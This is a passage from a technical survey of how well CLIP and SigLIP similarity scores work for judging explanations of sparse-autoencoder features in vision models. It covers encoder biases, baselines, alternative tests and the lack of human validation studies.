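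Since the types differ, an overall mean depends on how many features of each type there are. If colours have a lead of 0.7 and everything else a lead of 5.8, a layer with 10% colour features averages 5.3 and a layer with 40% averages 3.8, even if all the explanations are equally good. This could affect comparisons between layers. Zhang and colleagues report CLIP scores of 22.8, 24.9 and 26.6 for LLaVA's 8th, 25th and 32nd layers, from 100 features. Later layers may have better explanations, or they may have fewer features for colours and textures. Reporting scores by type would help to separate these two possibilities.

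### Large, central and first-named objects

CLIP also gives large objects in an image more weight than small ones. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) rendered images with two to five objects of controlled sizes. When an image had one large and three small objects, the single-object image with the most similar vector showed the large object 65% of the time with OpenAI's CLIP and 78% with SigLIP.

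They also matched COCO photographs with the names of the objects in them, which is closer to scoring an explanation. Of the four objects, the largest had the best-matching name in 51% of cases with OpenAI's CLIP and 47% with SigLIP. For the smallest, the figures were 10% and 11%.

The text encoder has a corresponding bias towards the first object a text names. Abbasi and colleagues took texts that list four objects, in the style of "pizza and apple and desk", and found the single-object text most similar to each. With OpenAI's CLIP, that text named the first object 50% of the time and the fourth 7%. With SigLIP, the figures were 58% and 10%.

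Abbasi and colleagues trace both biases to the same source. Large objects cover more patches and receive more attention when the image encoder combines the patches into one vector. In 200,000 sampled LAION images, the captions mostly named the largest object early, so training could transfer the image encoder's preference to the text encoder. Two sentence encoders trained only on text did not favour the first object, and CLIP's bias grew as training increased from 2 to 10 billion examples.

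The biases can reverse a comparison between texts. One test on COCO photographs compared a true caption with one that named an absent object. OpenAI's CLIP scored the true caption higher 64% of the time when the false caption named the absent object first, but only 26% of the time when the false caption named it last and the true caption named the largest object last. SigLIP's accuracy fell from 65% to 40%.

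"Bird perched on a branch" and "branch with a bird perched on it" mean the same thing as explanations of a feature. The second will probably score higher if only the branch is visible, because "branch" comes first. A method for writing explanations can therefore score higher because of word order alone. Rewriting every explanation to put the supposed trigger first reduces this risk, as does averaging the scores for both orders.

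An object's position in the image matters too. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on photographs of an object on, beside or under a table or chair. The models chose among four answers, such as "a chair" and "a pot and a chair", and only the answer that named both objects was correct. Objects on the furniture counted as central and the others as off-centre. All 17 models did worse on off-centre objects.

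| Model | Central object | Off-centre object |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9% | 31.9% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2% | 76.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6% | 46.0% |
| SigLIP, 512 pixels | 97.1% | 69.6% |

An object under a table may also be harder to see, so Chew and colleagues repeated the test with single objects of a fixed size on textured backgrounds. The models they plotted still did worse when the object was away from the centre. In the versions of CLIP they analysed further, patches away from the centre carried information about the objects there, but much of it was lost when the last layer combined the patches, because that step gave most of its attention to the centre.

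A masked image with a few visible patches in one corner resembles the single-object test. Correct explanations of features for watermarks, picture frames or skies may therefore score too low. Cropping around the active patches, or moving them to the middle before scoring, should reduce the problem. The same bias complicates the control that moves a mask elsewhere in the image, because moving it from the edge to the centre can by itself raise the score.

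Red markings are a less dependable remedy. Chew and colleagues drew red boxes around detected objects, which raised off-centre accuracy by up to 40 points for some models. The boxes made no difference for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/32 by 10 points. Ferrando and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use these two versions for scoring.

CLIP also has difficulty with things that usually accompany something else, such as branches behind birds. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) lists the categories that CLIP recognised best and worst in images with several labels. The best ten were prominent or had little connection to other categories, while the worst ten were inconspicuous or tended to appear alongside other things.

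### Word order and relations

CLIP will probably give "dog on a sofa" and "sofa on a dog", which contain the same words, nearly the same cosine similarity with any picture. Researchers call this bag-of-words behaviour, following an influential 2023 test by Yuksekgonul and colleagues that compared images with rearranged captions.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, repeated the comparison with swapped attributes. For an image of an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and "a blue square and an orange triangle". It chose correctly in 56%, 51% and 50% of cases on three synthetic datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

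CLIP's image and text vectors both encode which attribute belongs to which object. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear classifiers to name the colour of a given object in one of these datasets, and the classifiers were right 96% of the time from image vectors and 100% from text vectors. But the image and text vectors encode the pairing in ways that do not match, so the cosine between them hardly reflects it. Training does little to correct this, because a batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different arrangement. Applying a linear transformation to the text vectors, trained on captions with swapped attributes, made the cosine noticeably more sensitive to the pairing.

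If a feature responds to people riding horses, the masked CLIP score can support "person" and "horse", but it gives almost no support for "riding". A quick control is to score the explanation with its parts swapped. If "horse riding a person" scores the same as "person riding a horse", the score is evidence for the words but not for the relation between them. Masking helps with attributes when it leaves only one object visible, because a colour can then belong only to that object.

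*Auto-Comp* (2026) found that models trained with SigLIP's newer loss were consistently better at matching attributes to objects than models trained with CLIP's. The loss may not be the only reason, because all of the best models were also trained on the same dataset, WebLI. Every model still made frequent errors, including on very simple false captions.

SigLIP 2, which adds several training tasks to the original SigLIP training, does poorly on a stricter test. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) tested the base version of SigLIP 2 on images and texts that differ in one property. It also tested dividing the image into sections and the text into phrases before comparing them. The table gives accuracy at matching images to texts.

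| Property | Chance | SigLIP 2 | SigLIP 2, best result after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 25% | 17.0% | 97.7% |
| Material | 25% | 6.7% | 74.1% |
| Size | 25% | 39.1% | 19.5% |
| Quantity | 25% | 21.4% | 37.3% |

The chance level suggests that a model had to choose correctly for both images in a pair. If so, it fails whenever the same text has the higher cosine with both images, which would explain how SigLIP 2 falls below chance. Dividing the input is a promising way to handle explanations that mention several things. Each phrase gets its own score, and a low score can show which part is wrong. The method made results for size worse, perhaps because a separate section doesn't show how large something is relative to its surroundings.

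### Numbers and negation

CLIP is much better at detecting a wrong object than a wrong number. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) changed one word in each caption and measured how often the original caption was still more similar to the image. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the rate was 95% when the object was changed, 83% when the colour was changed and 66% when the number was changed. The score for an explanation such as "three birds" therefore depends mostly on the word "birds".

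In the same test, the base version of SigLIP preferred the original caption only 47% of the time after a change of object, which is no better than guessing. For SigLIP 2, the rate was 12% after the strongest changes. These results are hard to reconcile with SigLIP's good results elsewhere. For example, *Long Story Short* (2025) found that SigLIP did better on classification and short captions than the CLIP-based models it was compared with. One possible cause is missing padding, because SigLIP was trained on texts padded to a fixed length and produces poor vectors without it. Anyone who replaces CLIP with another encoder should first check that it can tell "dog" from "car" on obvious pictures.

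Negation can push the score in the wrong direction. "Branch without a bird" contains the word "bird", and a model that responds mostly to which words are present will move the text vector towards birds. The explanation could then score higher than "branch" alone on whole pictures of birds in trees, although it is false for all of them. Captions rarely mention what is absent, so training includes few examples that would correct this. Koishigarina and colleagues, summarising earlier work, list negation among the weaknesses of CLIP's text encoder, and researchers have since built a benchmark for negation, NegBench.

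The simplest fix is to split the explanation into its positive and negative parts. "Branch" should have a high cosine similarity with the masked images, and "bird" should have one no higher than it has with the masked images of unrelated features.

### Writing in the image

CLIP responds to written words, sometimes more than to the object they are written on. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) shows an ordinary photograph with the word "tiger" added. Such a change, called a typographic attack, can make CLIP classify the image as a tiger. This is probably because many web captions repeat words that appear in the picture, as the title of *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) suggests.

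*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) measured the effect with the Stroop test, which shows colour words written in ink of a different colour. At medium contrast between the letters and the background, CLIP matched the image with the written word 83% of the time and with the ink colour 17% of the time. At low contrast, the figures were 68% and 32%. CLIP matched every image with the ink colour only when the letters were the same colour as the background and therefore illegible.

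Some features represent written words. Zhang and colleagues found one in LLaVA for the word "Barcelona" on street signs and another for "Los" on traffic signs. CLIP's ability to read is useful here, because "Barcelona" should score well for the first feature. But "Barcelona" would also score well for a feature that responds to street signs in general if all five top images came from that city. Likewise, the name of a photo agency may score higher than "watermark" for a feature that responds to watermarks.

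Masking makes this more likely, because it can leave only the writing visible. One way to check is to replace the word in the top images with another of similar length and rerun both the subject model and CLIP. If the feature stays active while the score for "Barcelona" drops, it probably does not depend on that word. If the activation drops too, the explanation may be right, but it should specify the written name, not the city.

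### Specialist images and stereotypes

CLIP can score a specialist term correctly only if it has learned from captions what the term looks like. Radford and colleagues reported in 2021 that CLIP was weak on satellite images and on detecting tumours in lymph node images. If a feature in a medical model responds to dividing cells, "purple dots" could easily score higher than the correct term. CLIP has the same difficulty with many animal and plant species.

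*Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (2025) used SigLIP to compare every image in the ImageNet validation set with every class name. The similarities of correct and incorrect pairs were almost completely separate, with some errors. The paper illustrates the errors with pictures labelled African chameleon and American chameleon, which are hard to tell apart. A score near the top of the range may therefore support "chameleon" without supporting the species.

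CLIP is worth testing on labelled images of the concept and its closest alternatives before anyone relies on the score in a specialist field. If CLIP can't distinguish tumours from healthy tissue in labelled images, its score can't show whether a feature responds to tumours. An encoder trained on captions from that field is a better choice, but it needs its own baselines.

Stereotypes can distort scores for features that respond to people. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) used CLIP ViT-L/14 to classify 25,416 images of people in 42 professions. It labelled 78% of female doctors and 39% of male doctors as nurses, and correctly labelled 13% of the women and 37% of the men. Its predictions differed significantly by gender for 19 professions and by age for seven. For example, it recognised 89% of young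 guards but 45% of older ones.

These results come from classification rather than from scoring feature explanations, but both rely on the similarity of image and text vectors. If the top images of a doctor feature mostly show women, "nurse" may well score higher than "doctor". Averaging over more images does not help if most of them show women. Scoring the images of men and women separately would reveal the difference. Yasser and colleagues also disabled the four parts of the network they had linked most closely to gender bias. Their measure of bias, which runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.381 to 0.362, so this is not yet a practical fix.

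### The modality gap

Correct explanations have surprisingly low cosines, while poor matches still score well above zero. For InstructBLIP-7B, Zhang and colleagues report an average cosine, multiplied by 100, of 28.0 for explanations and 17.7 for random images.

One reason is the modality gap between image vectors and text vectors. Schrodi and colleagues found that two of the several hundred entries in CLIP's vectors are enough to tell images and texts apart perfectly. They trace both this gap and the object bias to information imbalance, meaning that images contain much that their captions omit. An image vector can therefore never fully match its caption. Once training has brought the correct pairs about as close as it can, it can still reduce the loss by moving incorrect pairs apart, which pushes images and texts into separate regions. In their experiments with synthetic images, the gap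 closed when the captions described every property that varied.

The effect on scores is easier to see if each vector is divided into an average and a remainder. Let $\bar v$ be the average of many image vectors and $\bar t$ the average of many text vectors, all of length 1 before averaging. With $v=\bar v+v'$ and $t=\bar t+t'$, the cosine is

$$\cos(v,t)=\bar v\cdot\bar t+\bar v\cdot t'+v'\cdot\bar t+v'\cdot t'.$$

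The first term is the same for every pair and sets the general level of the scores. The second depends only on the text and is high for generic texts that fit many images slightly. The third depends only on the image. Only the last term measures how well this text fits this image.

Subtracting the random-image baseline removes the first two terms, as long as the baseline uses the same kind of images as the score. For masked images, the baseline should use masked images from other features, not whole photographs. Removing the third term requires scoring other texts on the same images. In the table by concept type, colour explanations score 1.4 points more than the average explanation on random images, which is an example of the second term.

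Subtracting averages makes scores easier to interpret, but it does not make CLIP better at recognising things. Schrodi and colleagues shifted the vectors to close the gap between images and texts, which raised the cosines but did not improve accuracy. They also compared how images and texts rank the neighbours of each class, on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for reversed ones. Three sets of 100 ImageNet classes scored about 0.5, the value expected for unrelated rankings. Image and text vectors differ in arrangement as well as location, so shifting one set towards the other does not align them.

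A lower general level of cosines also does not mean that an encoder is worse. Across the 98 models, a larger gap went with slightly better performance, mainly because the models differed in size and training data. After accounting for such differences, Schrodi and colleagues found signs that a larger gap went with worse performance. It is therefore better to choose an encoder by its accuracy on known examples than by the cosines it produces.

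SigLIP's scores have a somewhat clearer meaning. Its loss treats each pair of an image and a text as a separate yes-or-no question and converts the cosine into a probability,

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\cos(v,t)+b)}},$$

where training sets $a$ and $b$. The same cosine thus always gives the same probability, whatever other texts are in the comparison. But SigLIP learned these probabilities from whole web images and their captions, so they may be wrong for masked images and feature explanations.

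### Length, prefixes and generic texts

Two explanations that make the same claim can get different scores because of their wording. A sentence can include more correct detail than a short phrase, but each detail changes the explanation's vector. If only two of the five top images show blossoms, adding "with blossoms" may raise the cosine for those two and lower it for the other three.

The bias towards the first object suggests that a long explanation's CLIP score depends mainly on its opening. OpenAI's version also accepts only 77 tokens (words or parts of words), and common implementations drop any text beyond that. Explanations are rarely that long, but an explainer's unedited answer can be.

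*Long Story Short* found that models that do well on long captions also tend to do well on tests of how words combine. SigLIP did about as well on long captions as two models trained on them, so it is a sensible second scorer for sentence-length explanations, provided the text is padded correctly.

Prefixes also matter. Radford and colleagues found that adding "A photo of a" before the class name improved CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, probably because captions are rarely single words. Hessel and colleagues put "A photo depicts" before each caption in CLIPScore. All explanations should have the same prefix, since different prefixes can favour one method over another. It is less clear whether "a photo of" helps on masked images, which hardly look like photographs.

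Generic explanations such as "a close-up of an object" can score reasonably well on almost any image. To find them, one can score every explanation on the same random images and inspect the explanations with the highest average scores. An explanation that scores 0.21 on its feature's images and 0.20 on random ones barely distinguishes the two, even if 0.21 is above the average across the SAE's features.

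A fixed template removes many of these differences. For example, a language model could rewrite every explanation as "a photo of" followed by a noun phrase of up to eight words, with the trigger first and no negation. Rewriting can change an explanation's claim, so someone should compare a sample of the rewritten texts with the originals. If one explanation method beats another on the original texts but not on the rewritten ones, its advantage probably came from the wording.

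### Subject models related to CLIP

CLIP similarity is a less independent check when the subject model is a version of CLIP or contains one. Joseph and colleagues train SAEs on CLIP ViT-B/32, the version Zhang and colleagues use for scoring. Zhang and colleagues study LLaVA-NeXT, whose vision encoder is a larger version of CLIP. Ferrando and colleagues use CLIP to score features from Gemma 3's SigLIP encoder, a close relative of CLIP.

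Suppose a feature in CLIP is active on pictures of tigers and on signs with the word "tiger". If CLIP is also the judge, it may place both kinds of image close to the text "tiger" and score that explanation highly for both, so the score would not show that the feature mixes an animal with a word. A similar problem could arise if the subject model confuses doctors with nurses, because a judge with the same stereotype would score either explanation highly on the same images.

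A judge related to the subject model may also be better at detecting what that model groups together, including patterns that another encoder would miss. But a high score then shows that two similar models agree, which is weaker evidence about what the images contain.

The problem may become more common as SigLIP 2 spreads. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) combined different vision encoders with language models, and the nine best combinations all used SigLIP 2. Someone who replaces CLIP with SigLIP 2 to get a stronger judge may therefore be scoring explanations with the subject model's own encoder.

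Scoring with several encoders helps if their errors differ. CLIP and SigLIP differ in loss and training data, but both are biased towards large objects, central objects and whatever a text names first. The result is uncertain if they disagree about which explanation is better, and even when they agree, a shared bias may be the reason. A stronger check is to show the images and explanations to people, starting with features for writing, textures, colours and professions, where CLIP scores are least reliable.

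## Whether the score separates good explanations from bad ones

A masked CLIP score of 0.19 is hard to interpret on its own, because mismatched images and texts can score almost as high. To find out whether the score separates good explanations from bad ones, a researcher has to score some bad ones too, and compare the results with those of other tests and with human judgement.

### Random images and random explanations

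Zhang and colleagues report that their explanations score 5.4 points higher on their own features' images than on random images, which shows that the explanations fit their own features' images better. An explainer that wrote the same vague sentence for every feature would score almost the same on both.

A wrong explanation can still score much higher on a feature's top images than on random photographs. Suppose "Bird perched on a branch" scores 0.290 on the whole top images of the branch feature and 0.170 on random photographs, while "thin, tangled branches" scores 0.225 and 0.165. The difference is then 0.120 for the wrong explanation and only 0.060 for the right one.

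A random-explanation baseline keeps the images and changes the text. The simplest version shuffles the explanations, so CLIP compares each feature's masked images with another feature's explanation. The real and shuffled sets contain the same texts and images, so neither generic wording nor unusual images can produce a difference between the two mean scores.

This baseline is harder to beat on some datasets than on others. If the features come from ImageNet, another feature's explanation will usually describe something quite different. But in a collection of bird photographs, it will probably describe a bird as well, so the feature's own explanation will outscore it by less, even if the explanations are just as good.

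### The controls of Ferrando and colleagues

Ferrando and colleagues ran two controls for their steering method on 1,000 features from the middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder. In one, they steered the blank image with a random direction of the same length as the feature's own. In the other, they used the direction of another feature chosen at random. They scored the resulting texts as explanations of the original feature, so the second control is close to a random-explanation baseline.

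The percentages in the table show where each result falls between the random-direction control (0%) and the best method (100%).

| Source of the explanation | CLIP score | IoU score | AUROC | Synthetic activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another feature's direction | 0.161 (−129%) | 0.138 (−18%) | 0.448 (2%) | 0.008 (0%) |
| Random direction | 0.179 (0%) | 0.149 (0%) | 0.439 (0%) | 0.008 (0%) |
| Steering | 0.186 (50%) | 0.204 (92%) | 0.691 (69%) | 0.353 (68%) |
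| Top-k, from masks | 0.190 (79%) | 0.206 (95%) | 0.740 (82%) | 0.365 (70%) |
| Steering-informed top-k, from masks | 0.193 (100%) | 0.209 (100%) | 0.806 (100%) | 0.518 (100%) |

All four measures rank the three real methods in the same order and above both controls, so the CLIP score contains information about quality. But a CLIP score difference of only 0.014 separates the random-direction texts from the best method, and rounding to three decimals can move the CLIP percentages for steering and top-k by about seven points either way.

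The two controls also differ much more on CLIP than on the other measures. This may be because the language model often writes a vague description for a random direction, which fits many masked images slightly, but a specific description of the wrong thing for another feature's direction. If so, an uninformative text scores roughly 0.179 and a specific but wrong one roughly 0.161. Top-k explanations score 0.011 higher than the random-direction control and 0.029 higher than the other-feature control.

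The paper doesn't report how much the difference varies from feature to feature, so it's unclear how often these leads hold for individual features. If the standard deviation of the difference were 0.03, the top-k explanation would score higher than the text from another feature's direction on about 83% of features, and higher than the text from a random direction on about 64%. The score would then identify most explanations that belong to a different feature, but it would often fail to tell a real explanation from a vague one.

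Both controls use texts from steering. Top-k explanations differ from these texts in style, so shuffled top-k explanations would be a better baseline for the top-k method.

### Significant but tiny differences

Over thousands of features, even tiny differences become significant, as the earlier comparison of top-k and steering-informed top-k showed. Ferrando and colleagues mark a method as significantly better if it beats both alternatives in a one-sided Mann-Whitney test. This test estimates how often a score drawn at random from one method is higher than a score drawn at random from the other. If the methods are equally good, the answer is 50%, and with $n$ features per method its standard error is

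$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{6n}}.$$

With all 7,690 features that were ever active, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, so a method needs to win only 50.8% of the random pairings to reach significance at the 5% level. With 1,000 features it needs about 52%, and with 100 about 57%.

The test also doesn't account for both methods explaining the same features. A paired test, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, would detect even smaller differences.

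On the 1,000 features, steering-informed top-k scores 0.003 higher than top-k on CLIP, which is about 10% of top-k's lead over the baseline of texts from other features' directions. On AUROC, it scores 0.066 higher, or 23% of the corresponding lead. Relative to top-k's lead over the baseline, the improvement is therefore more than twice as large on AUROC as on CLIP.

### How the IoU test works

The IoU test checks whether the explanation matches the right part of the image by comparing the active patches with the region that a segmentation model finds for the text. The sizes of the two regions strongly affect the score. If a feature is active on 30 patches of a dog's face, and the segmentation model outlines the whole dog, which covers 120 patches including those 30, the IoU is only 0.25, although "dog's face" is correct. If another feature is active on 300 patches of background, a wrong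 text whose region covers 400 patches, 210 of them active, gets an IoU of 0.43. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their explanations are accurate despite low IoU scores.

The score appears to separate good explanations from bad ones much better when the baseline is random images than when it is wrong texts. Zhang and colleagues report an average IoU of 0.20 for top images and 0.005 for random images, a ratio of 40. But a feature is inactive on most random images, so the overlap there is zero whatever the explanation is. Ferrando and colleagues tested wrong texts on the features' own top images, and these texts still scored 0.138 to 0.149, about 70% of the best method's 0.209. The papers also use different models and segmentation tools, but the choice of baseline probably explains most of the difference.

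The IoU test misses errors in an explanation that don't change which region is segmented, such as "dog" for a Dalmatian feature. It also depends on the segmentation model, which may find nothing for "wet surface" or "symmetry" even if the explanation is right.

### How the synthetic-image test works

In the synthetic-image test, Ferrando and colleagues give the explanation to an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, run the resulting images through the subject model and record the feature's mean activation on each. The synthetic activation score is the average of these values. They also draw the same number of random photographs from the ImageNet test set to compute the AUROC, which is the probability that a generated image activates the feature more than a random photograph does.

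Both controls have an AUROC below the 0.5 expected by chance. Random ImageNet photographs sometimes contain the feature's trigger, while pictures generated from an unrelated text rarely do. Even for AUROC, then, a control is a better reference point than the theoretical value.

Unlike a score on top images, this test can penalize an explanation that is too broad. If the generator draws a Dalmatian in one of ten pictures for the text "dog", the mean activation of a Dalmatian feature will be about a tenth of what "Dalmatian" would produce. If the feature is inactive on the other nine pictures and on nearly all random photographs, the AUROC is about 0.55, counting ties as half. The test does not penalize an explanation that is too narrow in the same way. If a feature responds to all Dalmatians, every picture of "a Dalmatian puppy on grass" may still activate it. The test can also reward a wrong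 explanation when the generator adds the feature's true trigger without being prompted for it. For example, "bird" may score well for a feature that responds to branches, because the generator may draw branches under birds.

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) note in *LINE* that the AUROC often saturates at its maximum, which makes good explanations hard to tell apart. Mean activation has no upper limit, but it isn't comparable across layers. Top-k explanations written from masks score more than four times as high in the later layer of Gemma 3 as in the middle one, but much of that difference may only reflect larger activations.

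Zaigrajew and colleagues use the test to write labels as well as to judge them. A language model proposes a label for a neuron, and an image generator makes five pictures from that label. After ten rounds and a summary step, the method selects the label with the highest mean activation. The selected labels reach impressive average AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.97 across six networks, but the AUROC is no longer an independent check on them because the method optimised something very close to it.

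### How the paired-prediction test works

*From Activation to Intervention* tests explanations in a way that is closer to their practical purpose. A judge reads the explanation, looks at two images and says which one activates the feature more, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

The two images in each pair must be more alike, by the subject model's own vectors, than 99% of randomly sampled pairs. If one showed a bird and the other a car, almost any description of a bird feature would be good enough. The feature must also respond very differently to the two images, with an activation above its 85th percentile on one and at most 15% of that value on the other. Each feature contributes five such pairs.

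This design penalises explanations that are too broad, because "bird" doesn't help choose between two birds. It doesn't test whether the explanation names the right location, and it leaves out intermediate activations. With only five pairs, a feature's accuracy can only be a multiple of 20%, which is too coarse to grade individual features.

The benchmark excludes features with more than 20% of their activation on the background. This removes many features like the branch feature, which are particularly at risk of contextual bias.

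### Four sets of explanations with nearly the same CLIP score

*From Activation to Intervention* contains the most direct comparison of CLIP similarity with paired prediction. It uses 200 features of the vision encoder DINOv3 from a dataset of North American birds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra wrote four sets of text explanations from different evidence.

The explainer always received a feature's top images. In some sets it also received bottom images, on which the feature is least active, or "interventions", which are reconstructions of the top images with the feature weakened and strengthened. The table gives the results for the text explanations.

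| Evidence given to the explainer | CLIP score | IoU score | Paired prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top images | 0.204 | 0.240 | 62.9% |
| Top images, interventions | 0.202 | 0.234 | 64.7% |
| Top images, bottom images | 0.202 | 0.248 | 67.3% |
| Top images, bottom images, interventions | 0.202 | 0.232 | 67.1% |

When the explainer also sees bottom images, paired prediction improves by 4.4 points, raising the margin over guessing by about a third, but the CLIP score falls by 0.002. The IoU score is highest for the set with the best predictions and lowest for the set with the second-best predictions, so it doesn't consistently rise with prediction performance either.

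The paper contrasts the flat CLIP and IoU scores with larger gains elsewhere, such as a rise from 66.3% to 74.8% on the same dataset and encoder. But in that experiment, the judge saw example images instead of a written explanation. CLIP scored only written explanations, so the fair comparison is with predictions made from written explanations.

The experiment has 1,000 pairs, so an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the four results were independent, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of 2.1 points, and the gap of 4.4 points would be about 2.1 standard errors. Using the same pairs for every set of texts makes the comparison more precise, but taking five pairs from each feature probably makes it less precise. Bottom images therefore probably improve accuracy, but the gap between 67.3% and 67.1% is too small to be meaningful.

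The CLIP scores are uncertain too. If single-feature scores have a standard deviation of 0.03, a mean over 200 features has a standard error of 0.002, as large as the whole range in the table. CLIP showed no improvement where paired prediction showed a modest one, but that doesn't prove CLIP would miss a large improvement.

With top images and overlays as the explanation, the judge was right 63.4% of the time in one experiment and 70.6% in another that appears to use the same set-up and number of features. The difference suggests further uncertainty in the results, and the paper doesn't explain it. The experiments may have used different sets of 200 features, in which case only results from the same experiment are comparable.

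The comparison also covers only one encoder and one dataset, and the dataset is hard for CLIP. Nearly every explanation describes part of a bird, and CLIP's vectors may barely distinguish "pale tail feathers" from "brown wing feathers". Text explanations were more useful on ImageNet, where the judge was right 74.1% of the time with DINOv3 features, but the paper gives no CLIP scores for ImageNet. The judge was also the same language model that wrote the explanations, and a person might find different explanations helpful.

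### Agreement with steering

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs of quality that don't depend on a score. They measured how similar each feature's top-k explanation was to its steering explanation, assuming that two methods are more likely to be right when they agree. They then kept only the features whose similarity was above a threshold, and raised the threshold step by step.

As the threshold rose, the remaining top-k explanations generally did better on both synthetic-image measures for Gemma 3 and InternVL3. Ferrando and colleagues note one exception, the CLIP score for Gemma 3.

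Agreement between the two methods may identify better explanations, and the CLIP score may not reflect the improvement. But raising the threshold also changes which features remain. The two methods may agree most often on common objects, which an image generator draws well, so the synthetic measures could rise even if the explanations are no better. The CLIP score could also stay flat because the remaining features have smaller masks. Comparing each explanation with shuffled ones on the same images, at every threshold, would help distinguish these possibilities.

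### Methods, features, layers and models

The score is most reliable for comparing methods that explain the same features, but even then it can rank them differently from the other tests. For InternVL3, when the explainer saw heatmaps, Ferrando and colleagues report a higher CLIP score for steering than for top-k (0.191 against 0.187) but a lower AUROC (0.655 against 0.775). In the later layer of Gemma 3, also with heatmaps, steering-informed top-k has a slightly lower CLIP score than top-k (0.186 against 0.187), but its synthetic activation is 34% higher. A difference of a few thousandths in CLIP score is too small to outweigh a clear opposite result on another test.

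Comparisons between features are much less reliable. Raw scores depend on the visible area, the type of concept and the wording. The standard error with five images was 0.017 in the earlier example, while top-k explanations score only 0.011 higher on average than texts from random directions. A feature that scores 0.20 may easily have a worse explanation than one that scores 0.18.

The evidence on layers conflicts. Zhang and colleagues found that scores rise with depth in LLaVA. The rise is too large to be sampling error, even with only 100 features, but it may only reflect a different mix of concepts across layers.

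The SAE's settings may affect the score nearly as much as the layer does. For the 25th layer, Zhang and colleagues report 24.9 in this comparison and 23.6 in their main experiment, which used a different SAE and 5,000 features. This 1.3-point gap is not much smaller than the 1.7-point gap between the 25th and 32nd layers.

In Gemma 3's vision encoder, CLIP scores are about the same or slightly lower in the later layer, while AUROC is higher for every method. AUROC may be misleading too, because later features could represent things that are easier to draw.

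*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) reports a study in which three people rated the description of each neuron, using single neurons from five layers of two image classifiers. Raters agreed most with the descriptions of neurons in very early and very late layers, so the ratings do not suggest that agreement rises steadily with depth. The study doesn't refute the result of Zhang and colleagues, because they used different networks and explanations. However, a rise in the CLIP score is not enough to show that deeper features are easier to explain.

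Comparisons between models have most of these problems. Zhang and colleagues report a lead over random images of 10.3 points for InstructBLIP, nearly double LLaVA's. But InstructBLIP's vectors do not correspond to squares of the picture, so its features may represent the whole image, and CLIP would then give higher scores even if the explanations were no better. A fair comparison would need the same explainer, the same images and similar visible areas, and would measure each model's lead over shuffled explanations within matching types of concept.

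### Human ratings

No published study appears to have correlated the masked CLIP score with human ratings of the same feature explanations. This is a serious gap because the score is meant to replace those ratings.

Across the six concept types that Zhang and colleagues distinguish, human agreement and the lead over random images correlate at about 0.4. With only six points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.9, so the data are compatible with a strong relation or with none.

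Better evidence exists for a related measure. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) showed raters an explanation and a set of images, asked them to select the images that contain the concept, and correlated these labels with the neuron's activations. The images covered the whole range of activations, not only the highest. The study compared five explanation methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. An automatic version of the measure replaces the raters with SigLIP.

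The two versions give similar rankings of the five methods. When SigLIP isn't used to combine the human ratings, the resulting order has a rank correlation of 0.7 with SigLIP's order for a ResNet-50 and is identical to it for a vision transformer. Linear Explanations, which ranks first, uses SigLIP to find its labels, so an automatic score from SigLIP is likely to favour it, but the human raters also put it first.

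This supports using a model like CLIP to compare several methods by their average scores. It doesn't validate the masked CLIP score, which uses only the top-activating images, hides most of each one, and includes no images where the feature is inactive. SigLIP also helped choose which images the raters saw.

Chiaburu and colleagues collected human judgements for a test that simulates activations. A captioning model describes each square of a four-by-four grid over the image. A language model then uses these captions and the explanation to predict how active the feature is in each square. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations across five top images and five random ones. Shuffling the captions reduced the average score from 0.35 to about −0.01, which shows that the predictions depend on what the images contain.

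In a survey, 16 people did a simpler version of the task for two features, "branches" and "water". Over 14 images, their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.87). Two features are too few for a general conclusion. The test also misses whatever the captions leave out, and most of the explanations it produced were rather generic.

Results for captions and generated images suggest some caution. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (2021) found that CLIPScore correlated at 0.28 with human ratings of how much of the important content a caption covers, but at only 0.17 with ratings of its accuracy. CLIPScore also did not rate human-written captions much higher than the best captioning model's, although human raters saw a clear difference. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) compared CLIP similarity with human ratings of how well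 generated art matches its prompts. CLIP agreed with people noticeably less than people agreed with one another (an average correlation of about 0.7).

Filling the gap for feature explanations would not cost much. In the crowdsourced study, Oikarinen and colleagues paid $0.72 per explanation for two raters and 90 images. At that price, rating two explanations for each of 100 features would cost $144. A researcher could then count how often the raters prefer the explanation with the higher masked CLIP score.

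### Scoring against rival explanations

The shuffled baseline gives an average for a whole set of features. To judge individual features, one can score each text on every feature's masked images. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of text $j$ on the images of feature $i$, with each feature's own explanation at $j=i$. The adjusted score is

$$d_i=s_{ii}-\bar s_{i\cdot}-\bar s_{\cdot i}+\bar s,$$

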